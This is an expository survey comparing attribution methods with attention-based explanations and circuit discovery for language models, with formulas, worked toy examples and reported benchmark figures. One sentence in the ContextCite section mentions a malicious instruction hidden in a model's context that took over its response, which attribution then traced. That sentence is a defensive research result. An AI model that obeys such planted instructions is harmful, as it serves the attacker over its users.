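# Circuit discovery and attention-based explanations as alternatives to attribution methods for language models

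## What do attribution methods say about a language model's decision?

A language model is a neural network that takes in a text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Attribution methods, a common way to explain one such output, score how much each part of the input, usually a word or a sentence, contributed to it. Gradient attribution computes the scores from derivatives of the output, while perturbation attribution removes or changes parts of the text and measures how the output changes. Two other approaches examine the network's internals. Attention-based explanations use the weights with which a model combines words as a measure of importance, and circuit discovery searches for the small set of internal parts that produces a behaviour. Whether either could replace attribution depends on what attribution provides and where it fails.

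### One prompt through a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers, networks that process a text as a sequence of vectors. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) introduces the design with the prompt "A report about the Impressionists", which the model continues with "has". Why does the model choose "has" over "have", when the nearest noun is plural?

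The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding. The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, a vector at each token's position that every layer reads from and adds to.

Each layer holds two kinds of component. Attention heads move information between positions. At position $i$, a head multiplies the residual vector by a learned matrix $W_Q$ to get a query $q_i$. For every position $j$ up to and including $i$, it also computes a key $k_j$ (with a matrix $W_K$) and a value $v_j$ (with a matrix $W_V$). The match between the query and the keys sets the attention weights:

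$$a_{i,j} = \frac{\exp\left(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k}\right)}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp\left(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_k}\right)}$$

Here $d_k$ is the length of a key vector. The formula is a softmax, a function that turns a list of numbers into positive shares that sum to 1. The head sums the values, weighted by these shares, multiplies the sum by an output matrix $W_O$, and adds the result to the residual stream at position $i$. So $W_Q$ and $W_K$ (together the QK circuit) determine where a head attends, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ (the OV circuit) determine what it copies from there. The model predicts the next word from the last position only, so in the example one or more heads must move the information that the subject is singular from "report" to the end of the prompt.

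The other kind of component, the MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, works on one position at a time. It multiplies the residual vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result back to the residual vector. After the final layer, another matrix turns the last position's vector into a raw score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Because every component adds its output to the residual vector, each logit is a sum of one contribution per component, if we treat the rescaling step before the final matrix as fixed.

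Explaining why a model predicts "has" first requires choosing a number to explain. The logit of "has" alone reflects grammar, topic and style. The logit difference, which is the logit of "has" minus the logit of "have", cancels whatever raises both equally, so it mostly reflects the choice between singular and plural. Ferrando and colleagues credit this contrastive form of attribution to Yin and Neubig (2022).

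### Scores from gradients

The gradient of the chosen number $f$ with respect to a token's embedding $x_i$ measures how fast $f$ changes as the embedding moves slightly. Gradient times input is the dot product of this gradient and the embedding, $\nabla_{x_i} f \cdot x_i$, and needs a single backward pass through the network. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes the product as a first-order estimate of how much the output would change if the input were zero. The estimate is good only if $f$ is nearly linear between zero and the actual input, and in a deep network it often isn't.

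Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed integrated gradients to deal with the bends. The user picks a baseline $x'$, an input that stands for the absence of information, and the method averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the real input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\left(x' + \alpha (x - x')\right)}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

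In practice this takes 20 to 300 gradient computations. The scores add up exactly to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. The drawback is that the method needs a baseline, $x'$. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest all-zero embeddings for text, but Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a set of course notes on attribution, also lists padding tokens, mask tokens, average embeddings and random text, and warns that the choice can change the scores dramatically. Also, most points on the straight line between the baseline and the input don't correspond to any actual word.

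### Scores from removing text

Leave-one-out ablation, the simplest perturbation method, deletes one token, runs the model again, and records the drop in $f$. A text of $n$ tokens needs $n$ extra runs. However, the method never tests the effect of deleting two tokens together.

Surrogate methods remove many different combinations of parts of the input and fit a simple model to the results. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which draws random subsets of the words in a text, records the classifier's output on each, and fits a linear model that gives more weight to subsets close to the original. The coefficients are the words' scores. The paper's best-known example is a classifier that distinguished newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME traced one of its predictions to words such as "Posting" and "Host",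 which have nothing to do with religion, a problem that the accuracy figure alone could not reveal. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, replaced LIME's hand-picked weighting with one from game theory. Their method, SHAP, approximates the Shapley value of each part $i$ of the input:

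$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|! \, (n - |S| - 1)!}{n!} \left[ f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S) \right]$$

$N$ is the set of all $n$ parts, and $f(S)$ is the output when only the parts in $S$ are present. The score of part $i$ is the average change in the output when that part is added, taken over every possible order of adding the parts one by one. Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of scores, only this one has all three of these properties: the scores sum to the output, absent parts get zero, and a part's score never falls when a change to the model increases that part's contribution or leaves it the same. The scores are approximated because an exact calculation needs on the order of $2^n$ runs.

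*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the uniqueness theorem applies only once someone has defined $f(S)$. With text, that could mean deleting the missing words, replacing them with a placeholder, or averaging over likely substitutes. The scores are unique for each definition but can differ between definitions.

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) is probably the most practical method based on these ideas for current language models with long inputs. It treats whole sentences as the parts, deletes random subsets of them, and fits a linear model to the probability of the original response on a logit scale. It uses Lasso, which pushes most coefficients to zero. This suits the data because a given statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences, while leave-one-out would need 98 runs.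 Across three benchmarks and two models, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, gradient norms, averaged attention weights and text similarity. When a malicious instruction hidden in the context had taken over the response, ContextCite ranked that instruction as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues also distinguish contributive attribution, which identifies the text that caused a statement, from corroborative attribution, which identifies text that supports it. If a model misreads a sentence and writes something false as a result, the sentence contributed to the statement but does not corroborate it. The citations that chatbots print are usually meant as corroboration.

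### When two words do the same job

Attribution methods can disagree even on a function with two inputs. Let $f(x_1, x_2) = \min(1, x_1 + x_2)$, with the input at (1, 1) and the baseline at (0, 0). For example, $x_1$ and $x_2$ could represent the words "awful" and "dreadful" in a film review, either of which is enough for a verdict of "negative".

At (1, 1) the sum is 2, which is above the cap, so a small change in either input doesn't affect the output and both gradients are 0. Setting $x_1$ to zero leaves $\min(1, 0 + 1) = 1$, so leave-one-out also gives 0. Integrated gradients follow the line $(\alpha, \alpha)$, where the output is $\min(1, 2\alpha)$. The derivative for each input is 1 until $\alpha = 0.5$ and 0 afterwards, which averages to 0.5. Shapley values average over the two orders in which the inputs can be added. Whichever input is added first raises the output from 0 to 1 and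 the other adds nothing, so each gets an average of 0.5.

| Method | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Shapley values | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The cause is that the two inputs are redundant. Either can make up for a change to the other, so changing one alone cannot show that the output depends on both. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses a small network to show that gradients and single perturbations both fail in this way, and calls the problem saturation. Such redundancy is common in text because writers repeat themselves.

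A score of 0 correctly reflects that deleting "awful" leaves the verdict unchanged, so we can't conclude that 0.5 is right and 0 is wrong. The two methods that give 0.5 also disagree in some cases. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at (1, 3) with a baseline of zero, integrated gradients give the whole score of 1 to $x_1$, while Shapley values split it evenly. Sundararajan and colleagues, who give this example, concede that a preference for either answer is "somewhat subjective". They had also argued that integrated gradients follow uniquely from a few reasonable axioms, but other researchers found counterexamples, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) rebuilt the case on different sets of axioms.

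### Faithful or merely convincing

If the axioms do not settle which scores to trust, researchers have to test the scores. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue for separating faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model used, from plausibility, which is how convincing it looks to people. They give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a plausible but unfaithful explanation, and call this possibly the worst case. They argue that human raters cannot test for faithfulness, because a person who already knew how the model reached its answer would not need the explanation. They also regard perfect faithfulness as unattainable and want researchers to measure degrees of it.

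The two standard measurements both rely on removal. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets, define them for a set $r$ of top-scoring tokens, where $m(x)$ is the model's probability for its original answer:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r)$$

Comprehensiveness is the drop in probability after removing the tokens an explanation ranks highest, and sufficiency is the drop when only those tokens are kept. A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and a small drop for sufficiency. The two measures can disagree sharply. In the toy example, an explanation that selects only $x_1$ scores 0 on both, which is perfect for sufficiency and the worst possible score for comprehensiveness.

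Attribution methods also get uneven scores in practice. On a dataset where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, DeYoung and colleagues measured a comprehensiveness of 0.437 for LIME, 0.180 for gradients and 0.081 for random scores. On sufficiency, where lower is better, gradients (0.472) barely improved on random scores (0.487), and LIME reached 0.389. These tests favor LIME because they consist of deletions, and LIME fits its scores to the effects of deletions.

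A more basic weakness of perturbation methods is that deleting words produces unnatural text. The model may never have seen anything like a review with a fifth of its words missing during training, so its probability could drop because important evidence is gone or because the input no longer makes sense. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that the results then depend partly on accidents such as the model's random initial weights. This affects both the scores that perturbation methods produce and the tests of those scores. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) describes a partial remedy, which is to blank out a random share of each token's embedding in proportion to its score, so that no token is removed entirely. Deleting whole sentences, as ContextCite does, probably also leaves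 more natural text than deleting words.

### What no complete and linear method can guarantee

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines what a user can safely infer from attribution scores. Suppose the user sees one feature's score and wants to know whether the model's output rises, falls or stays the same when that feature changes slightly. The user may apply any rule to turn the score into an answer.

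The theorem covers every method that is complete and linear. Completeness means, as before, that the scores sum to the difference between the output and the (average) output at the baseline. Linearity means that if a model is just a sum of separate functions, one per feature, then each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP satisfy both. Bilodeau and colleagues also assume that the baseline lies at least partly outside the small neighbourhood in question, and that the class of possible models is rich enough to include piecewise linear functions, as ordinary neural networks are. Under these conditions, for any rule whatsoever,

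$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Specificity is the probability that the rule keeps a hypothesis that is true of the model, and sensitivity is the probability that it rejects one that is false, both for the least favourable model in the class. A coin flip gives a specificity and sensitivity that sum to one, and no rule that uses only the attribution scores can guarantee a higher sum.

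With a single feature, completeness fixes the score at $f(x) - f(x')$, where $x$ is the input and $x'$ is the baseline. Consider two models with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1. The first model's output rises steadily from 0 to 1, while the second's rises to 2 at the halfway point and falls back to 1. Both get a score of 1, but a small increase in the feature from its input value raises the first model's output and lowers the second's. The proof generalises this example by showing that for any local behaviour and any score, there is a model that has both, because its behaviour far from the input can be chosen to produce that score. A positive score therefore does not imply that increasing the feature increases the output, and a score of zero does not imply that the model ignores the feature.

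This is a worst-case result, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed near random guessing in almost all cases. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did on the images.

Much remains possible, however. For sufficiently small changes, the plain gradient answers the user's question perfectly. The theorem does not apply to leave-one-out, which is not complete (its scores in the toy example sum to 0, not 1) and directly measures the effect of each single deletion. More generally, a user with a specific question can query the model repeatedly. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 evaluations would detect sensitivity to any of ten features more than 90% of the time with no false alarms, provided the output never changes faster than the input.

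They tested no language models, and their proof concerns features that vary continuously, whereas a word is either present or absent. But the same problem arises with deletions. The functions $0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2$ and $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ both get scores of 0.5 and 0.5 at (1, 1). Someone who sees only these scores cannot tell whether deleting $x_1$ would halve the output, as it does for the first function, or leave it unchanged, as it does for the second.

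Later impossibility results focus on redundant features. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that per-feature scores fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups instead. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when features carry overlapping information, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once.

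### Three questions, one score

People want an explanation to answer at least three questions: which input mattered, which internal parts produced the output, and what would change it. For the prompt about the Impressionists, the first question is whether "has" depended on "report". The second is which attention heads carried the information that "report" is singular to the end of the prompt. The third is whether the model would predict "have" instead if the text said "reports", or if one of those heads were switched off.

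Attribution addresses the question about inputs and does not cover heads or layers. Bilodeau's theorem is a reason not to read attribution scores as predictions about changes, although leave-one-out does predict the effect of one particular deletion. Circuit discovery starts from the question about internal parts. Attention is harder to place, because the weights belong to internal components but explanations built on them usually end in a score per token. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) accordingly groups attention-based explanation with gradient and perturbation methods, and puts mechanistic interpretability, which includes circuit discovery, under a separate heading.

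Attention-based explanations are about as old as the attribution methods they might replace. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite attention-based explanations of translation models from 2017, the year integrated gradients and SHAP appeared and one year after LIME. Only the work on circuits in transformers is clearly newer than the attribution methods.

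## How are attention weights turned into an explanation?

An attention-based explanation has to reduce many weights to one score per input token. BERT-base, the model in many of the early studies, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so it computes 144 attention weights for every pair of tokens in a text. BERT is an encoder, so its heads can attend to tokens on both sides of a position. Llama and most other models that generate text are decoders, whose heads can attend only to the current token and earlier ones. Researchers disagree about whether attention weights show what a model relied on at all, and the methods for reducing the weights to scores also differ in how much of the model's computation they take into account.

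### Raw weights

The simplest method takes one layer, averages the weights over its heads, and reads off the row for the position that produces the output. In a decoder, this is the last position. In a BERT classifier, it is the special classification token at the start of the text, whose final vector determines the predicted class. The scores require almost no extra computation because the model already computes the weights. Averaging treats all heads alike, but some later methods learn which heads to rely on.

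However, attention weights refer to positions, and after the first layer each position holds a mixture of information from several tokens. Suppose that in the prompt "A report about the Impressionists", an early head copies the singular number of "report" to the position of "about", and a later head copies it from there to the final position. An explanation based on the later head's weights would then attribute the information to "about", although it came from "report".

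In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) tested how closely attention weights match the importance of input tokens. They trained a small six-layer encoder to predict whether the next verb is singular or plural, for example after "the key to the cabinets". It was right 96% of the time. They then compared the classification token's attention weights with a leave-one-out test that replaces each token with a placeholder. Over 2,000 sentences, the average rank correlation was 0.69 in the first layer, but between -0.11 and 0.29 in the other five. In the examples they plotted, the weights above the third layer were almost uniform.

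### Rollout and flow

Attention rollout, the first of two remedies that Abnar and Zuidema proposed, follows the weights back through all the layers to the input tokens. It has to allow for the residual stream, because each position also keeps its own vector when a head adds something to it. Rollout assumes that the two parts count equally. If $W_\ell$ is the matrix of head-averaged weights in layer $\ell$ and $I$ is the identity matrix, which stands for each position keeping what it has, then

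$$A_\ell = 0.5\,W_\ell + 0.5\,I, \qquad R = A_L A_{L-1} \cdots A_1$$

Row $i$ of $R$ contains the scores of all input tokens for position $i$.

Take a decoder with three tokens and two layers. In layer 1, the last token attends to the three tokens with weights (0.2, 0.6, 0.2). Mixing in the identity turns this into (0.1, 0.3, 0.6). The second token attends equally to the first token and itself, which becomes (0.25, 0.75, 0), and the first token can only attend to itself. In layer 2, the last token's row after mixing is (0.05, 0.15, 0.8). Its rollout scores are the layer 1 rows, weighted by these three numbers:

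$$0.05\,(1, 0, 0) + 0.15\,(0.25, 0.75, 0) + 0.8\,(0.1, 0.3, 0.6) = (0.1675,\ 0.3525,\ 0.48)$$

The first token's score of 0.1675 is the sum of contributions from three routes. In layer 2, 0.05 comes directly from the first position and 0.0375 comes through the second position. The other 0.08 had already reached the last position in layer 1.

Attention flow, the second remedy, treats the same numbers as pipe capacities. A route carries as much as its narrowest pipe allows, whereas rollout multiplies the weights along it. In the example, the most that can flow to the first token is 0.05 + 0.15 + 0.1 = 0.3. The second token gets 0.15 + 0.3 = 0.45 and the third gets 0.6. The ranking stays the same, but the scores no longer sum to 1 and are closer together in relative terms. In deeper networks the routes share pipes, so finding the maximum flow requires a special algorithm whose computation grows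 with the fourth power of the text's length, which means that doubling the text takes 16 times as much computation.

On the verb task, both methods matched the placeholder test much better than raw weights did. In the last layer, the correlation was 0.29 for raw weights, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. This large improvement did not carry over to a larger model, DistilBERT (a compressed version of BERT). When Abnar and Zuidema compared the scores with input gradients on film reviews, the correlations were 0.09 for raw weights, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

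*Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers* (Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke, 2025) cites a proof that attention flows are Shapley values and that raw attention weights cannot be. But these Shapley values divide up the flow through the attention graph, and that flow may have little to do with the model's output.

Both methods leave out the MLP layers and the content that the heads copy. They also don't use the output, so the scores for the Impressionists prompt would be identical whether we asked about "has" or "have". *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore uses words such as "influence" only for the propagation that rollout defines, not for what happens to the model's hidden vectors.

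Abnar and Zuidema warn that attention rollout and attention flow will both favor early tokens in a decoder unless the user corrects for this. Every later position can attend to the first token, but the first token can attend only to itself, so any share that reaches it stays there. Deiseroth, Deb and colleagues (*AtMan*, 2023) adapted rollout to a decoder and tested it on SQuAD, a dataset of questions about short passages. Rollout reached an average precision of 23.1, against 73.7 for their own method, which changes the attention to each token and measures the effect on the output. They considered attention flow too computationally demanding for large language models.

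### The size of what a head copies

A large attention weight has little effect if the vector it multiplies is tiny. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, start from the fact that a head's output at position $i$ is a weighted sum,

$$y_i = \sum_j a_{i,j}\, f(x_j)$$

where $f(x_j)$ is the value vector of token $j$ after multiplication by the output matrix $W_O$. They score each token by the length of its term in the sum, $a_{i,j}\,\lVert f(x_j) \rVert$. Attention weights reflect only the QK circuit, and the length brings in the OV circuit.

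Multiplying each token's attention weight by the length of its vector can reverse the ranking of the tokens. If three tokens have weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 and their vectors have lengths of 5, 1 and 0.2, the scores are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.12, so the token with the smallest weight ranks first.

The lengths in this example vary more than usual. In BERT, a head's lengths typically lie within about 22% of their average, although in the most variable head they ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. The variation is systematic, and it helps explain an earlier finding that BERT's heads give very large weights to the separator token, a marker between two passages, even though changing those weights barely affects the model's predictions. In 992 extracts from Wikipedia, Kobayashi and colleagues found that weight and length had a rank correlation of -0.69 for separator tokens, so the two largely cancelled out, compared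 with only -0.06 for ordinary words. A head with nothing useful to copy apparently puts its weight on a token whose vector is close to zero. BERT also reduces the influence of common words through the lengths and not through the weights. A word's frequency rank had a correlation of 0.75 with length and 0.06 with weight.

The norm-based scores also improved word alignment, the task of matching each word of a translation to its source. In a German-to-English model, the error rate in the best layer was 29.8% with attention weights and 25.0% with the norm-based scores, compared with 28.4% for fast_align, a dedicated alignment tool. The test measured agreement with human alignments, so it shows that the scores are useful but doesn't show that they are faithful.

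A follow-up by the same group, *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021), used lengths to check rollout's assumption that attention and the residual stream count equally. It found that the share coming from other positions was "considerably below 0.5". If the share in the rollout example were 0.2, the last token's score would rise from 0.48 to 0.77, and the first token's would fall from 0.17 to 0.06.

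A vector's length doesn't measure its direction. Two long vectors can cancel each other out, and a long vector may point in a direction that no later layer uses. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (Mohebbi, Zuidema and colleagues, 2023) partly addresses this with value zeroing. As *How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?* (2024) describes it, value zeroing sets one token's value vector to zero and measures how much the direction of the vector at the target position changes, as a cosine distance. This is a perturbation method that operates inside the model. It needs a separate calculation for each token and, like rollout, doesn't refer to a particular output. Mohebbi and colleagues report that it beat other methods in three kinds of test, all on encoders, and point out that there is no gold standard for what happens inside a model.

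### Weighting attention by gradients

To tie the scores to a particular output $f$, a method can multiply each attention weight by the gradient of $f$ with respect to that weight:

$$s_{i,j} = \max\left(0,\ a_{i,j}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_{i,j}}\right)$$

The gradient measures how much the output would rise if the head attended slightly more to token $j$. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) popularized this kind of gradient-weighted attention, in a method that also passes relevance scores back through the network. Grad-SAM, a simpler version from 2021, averages $s_{i,j}$ over all heads and layers.

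The gradient also accounts for the direction of each vector. A head's output is the sum of the terms $a_{i,j}\,f(x_j)$, so the gradient with respect to $a_{i,j}$ is the dot product of $f(x_j)$ with the direction that raises the model's output. In the three-token example, suppose the first token's long vector points mostly against that direction and has a dot product of -4, while the other two have dot products of 0.9 and 0.2.

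| Score | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.1 | 0.3 | **0.6** |
| Norm-based score | **0.5** | 0.3 | 0.12 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 0 | **0.27** | 0.12 |

Each method picks a different token as the most important. Token 1 scores zero only because of the cut-off, which makes it look the same as an irrelevant token. Without the cut-off, its score would be -0.4, the largest of the three in magnitude, because the token strongly lowers the output.

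Gradient-weighted attention is partly a gradient attribution. The product $a \cdot \partial f / \partial a$ is gradient times input, with an attention weight in place of a word embedding. Eggen and colleagues derive it as a first-order estimate of the output around attention weights of zero, and they note that it assumes the model is locally linear. Gradient-weighted attention therefore shares the weaknesses of gradients, including saturation. For the film review with both "awful" and "dreadful", the gradients with respect to the attention weights also vanish.

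Adding more theory does not necessarily change this. Eggen and colleagues compute Shapley values from gradient-weighted attention, which avoids running the model on many subsets of the text. In the simplest of their three versions, the value of a set of tokens is the sum of their scores from the classification token's row, so each token's Shapley value equals its original score.

### Passing relevance back through attention

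Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) distributes the output score backward, one layer at a time, to the input tokens. The total should stay the same at every step. In a linear layer, each input receives a share of the score in proportion to what it contributed to the sum. Attention is harder because it contains two nonlinear operations, the softmax and the multiplication of two matrices that both depend on the input.

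AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues published in 2024, adds a rule for each. When a head multiplies its attention weights by the values, half of the relevance goes to the weights and half to the values. The weights' half then has to pass through the softmax. If $z_j$ is the match between query and key before the softmax, and $R(a_j)$ is the relevance that has arrived at the attention weight $a_j$, then

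$$R(z_j) = z_j \left( R(a_j) - a_j \sum_m R(a_m) \right)$$

This comes from a first-order approximation of the softmax. The method then splits the relevance evenly between the queries and keys. An older variant, CP-LRP, treats the attention weights as constants and sends all the relevance to the values.

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) identifies problems with both rules. For example, a network can multiply three inputs with the values 2, 3 and 4 by first multiplying 2 by 3 and then multiplying the result by 4. The relevance of 24 is split evenly in the last step, so the 4 gets 12 and the other two inputs get 6 each. A network that first multiplies 3 by 4 instead gives 12 to the 2 and 6 to each of the others. Both networks compute the same function, and setting any input to zero lowers the output by 24 in either one. The scores thus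 depend on the order of multiplication, which has no effect on the model's behaviour.

To see whether this happens in trained networks, You and colleagues built two image classifiers with simplified attention that has no softmax. The classifiers had the same weights and differed only in the order of multiplication. Their AttnLRP scores had a correlation of 0.79, while the correlation was exactly 1 for integrated gradients and for leave-one-out. Ordinary attention has a softmax between the two multiplications, so they can't be reordered to repeat the test.

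They examined the softmax rule on BERT models that classify film reviews, using short texts from the SST dataset and longer ones from IMDB. The table gives the average correlation with leave-one-out, then a deletion score, which compares removing the lowest-ranked tokens first with removing the highest-ranked first. A higher deletion score is better.

| Method | Correlation, SST | Correlation, IMDB | Deletion score, SST | Deletion score, IMDB |
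|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | -0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | -0.72 |
| Rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 1 | 0.78 | 3.14 |

On the short reviews, skipping the softmax more than doubled the agreement with leave-one-out. When You and colleagues skipped it in only some of the layers, agreement improved most for the middle and late ones. They suggest that the first-order approximation becomes inaccurate where the matches are large but similar. The attention weights then look nearly equal, although removing one token could still change a lot.

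On the longer reviews, the difference almost disappeared. Leave-one-out itself also had worse deletion scores than both LRP variants. Those scores depend on removing many tokens together, which leave-one-out never tests. A low correlation with leave-one-out therefore shows that AttnLRP can't serve as a less compute-intensive substitute for it, but doesn't prove that AttnLRP is unfaithful.

According to *Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025), existing versions of LRP for transformers also ignore the positional encoding, the part of the model that represents word order. Some relevance should go to it, so the total relevance does not stay constant when it is left out.

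In practice, LRP also uses gradients. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) describes an implementation that replaces parts of the standard backward pass with the LRP rules, then multiplies the resulting gradient by the input. So AttnLRP, like gradient-weighted attention, is a modified gradient attribution method that treats attention specially.

### PageRank on the attention graph

*PR-XAI* (Azarkhalili, Li and Libbrecht, July 2026) applies PageRank, the algorithm Google's founders devised to rank web pages, to a graph of attention. The graph has one node for every token at every layer, including the input, so a six-token sentence in a six-layer model gives 42 nodes. The edges between neighbouring layers carry attention weights (in the variant PR-A), their gradients (PR-G) or the gradient-weighted attention described above (PR-AG). PageRank then simulates a random walk that follows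 an edge 85% of the time and otherwise jumps to a random node. The more often the walk visits a node, the higher that node's score. An earlier method, *Generalized Attention Flow* (Azarkhalili and Libbrecht, 2025), kept the pipes of attention flow but changed what determines their capacities.

Azarkhalili and colleagues tested PR-XAI on five datasets of reviews and news. They masked the highest-scoring 10% of tokens, then 20%, and so on up to 90%, and averaged the drop in the predicted probability. This average is a form of comprehensiveness. The table shows some of the 16 methods they compared.

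| Method | Signal | SST2 | IMDB | Yelp | Amazon | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | attention | 0.348 | 0.329 | 0.383 | 0.353 | 0.301 |
| Rollout | attention | 0.322 | 0.354 | 0.260 | 0.304 | 0.249 |
| PR-A | attention | 0.372 | 0.361 | 0.394 | 0.387 | 0.381 |
| Integrated gradients | gradients | 0.401 | 0.350 | 0.409 | 0.434 | 0.393 |
| PR-AG | both | 0.412 | 0.380 | 0.437 | 0.443 | 0.402 |

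PR-AG had the best score of the 16 methods on every dataset except Yelp, where an LRP method reached 0.443. PageRank with attention alone improved on rollout but scored worse than integrated gradients on four of the five datasets. It took the lead only when gradients were added, and even then its advantage over integrated gradients was at most 0.03.

PR-AG also did better on longer texts. Azarkhalili and colleagues added 100 to 200 tokens of neutral text on either side of film reviews and checked how many of the top-ranked 10% of tokens still came from the review. The share was 71% for PR-AG, 67% for a version of SHAP and 61% for raw attention.

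Azarkhalili and colleagues say that PR-XAI does not currently work on decoders, which include the models most people now use. In a decoder, information flows only from earlier to later tokens, so the walk would pile up importance at the end of the text.

### Methods for models that generate text

Two recent methods are designed for decoders. Grad-ELLM combines attention with gradients at each step of generation. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, compute the gradient of the next token's logit with respect to a layer's attention output. They take its dot product with each token's value vector, multiply by the token's weight, set negative results to zero, and combine the results across layers. For the weights, they rescale the raw query-key scores to run from 0 to 1, because softmax tends to put nearly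 all the weight on a few tokens. With ordinary attention weights, the calculation for a single head would equal gradient-weighted attention.

Huang and Chan also corrected the test by transforming the scores so that every method keeps the same expected share of the text. Earlier soft versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency blank out each token at random, with a probability that depends on its score, so methods with higher scores overall keep more of the text. On IMDB reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average and raw attention only 17, so the results were not comparable.

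Grad-ELLM had the best average comprehensiveness on both models tested, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. It averaged 0.919 on one and 0.520 on the other, compared with 0.887 and 0.517 for DeepLIFT, a gradient-like method that came second. This lead is fragile, since the higher average depends on one dataset of yes-or-no questions, BoolQ, where Grad-ELLM scored 2.398. Without BoolQ, its average on that model would be 0.55, slightly below the 0.57 of raw last-layer attention. On the other model, random scores averaged 0.499, close to Grad-ELLM's 0.520. No method led clearly on sufficiency.

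MACS, the other method for decoders, uses attention alone. Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, look for input tokens that receive strong attention in every layer. At each step of generation, they take the largest weight that any head in a layer gives to an input token. They multiply this by 0.8, add 0.2 so that one weak layer cannot wipe out a token's score, and then multiply the results across layers. With two layers, a token whose largest weights are 0.5 and 0.5 scores 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. A token with 0.9 and 0.1 scores 0.92 × 0.28 = 0.26, although its weights have the same sum. (MACS also spreads the attention on previously generated words evenly over the input, but leaving out this step made almost no difference.)

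Lan and colleagues tested MACS with Llama 3.1 8B on 350 SQuAD questions. The first column of results shows how well each method ranked the tokens of the correct answer in the passage (1 is perfect). The second shows how much more the model's response changed when they masked the highest-ranked tokens than when they masked the lowest-ranked.

| Method | Finding the answer | Masking test |
|---|---|---|
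| Random scores | 0.113 | -0.006 |
| Rollout | 0.147 | 0.082 |
| AtMan | 0.315 | 0.055 |
| AttnLRP | 0.565 | 0.323 |
| MACS | 0.601 | 0.315 |

MACS matched AttnLRP within the margin of error on the masking test, and it ran faster and used less memory. In a separate test on news summaries, the model generated 7.46 tokens per second without an explanation, 5.69 with MACS and 3.49 with AttnLRP. Peak memory was 16.1 gigabytes without an explanation, 18.0 with MACS and 24.1 with AttnLRP.

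The answer-finding result deserves less weight than the masking result. The answer-finding test scores a method on whether it highlights the words a human would expect, which is closer to measuring plausibility than faithfulness. It also uses only the best moment in each response, and picking that moment requires knowing the answer. In 98% of cases, MACS peaked before the model began to write the answer. Lan and colleagues take this as a sign that the model looks up the answer in advance.

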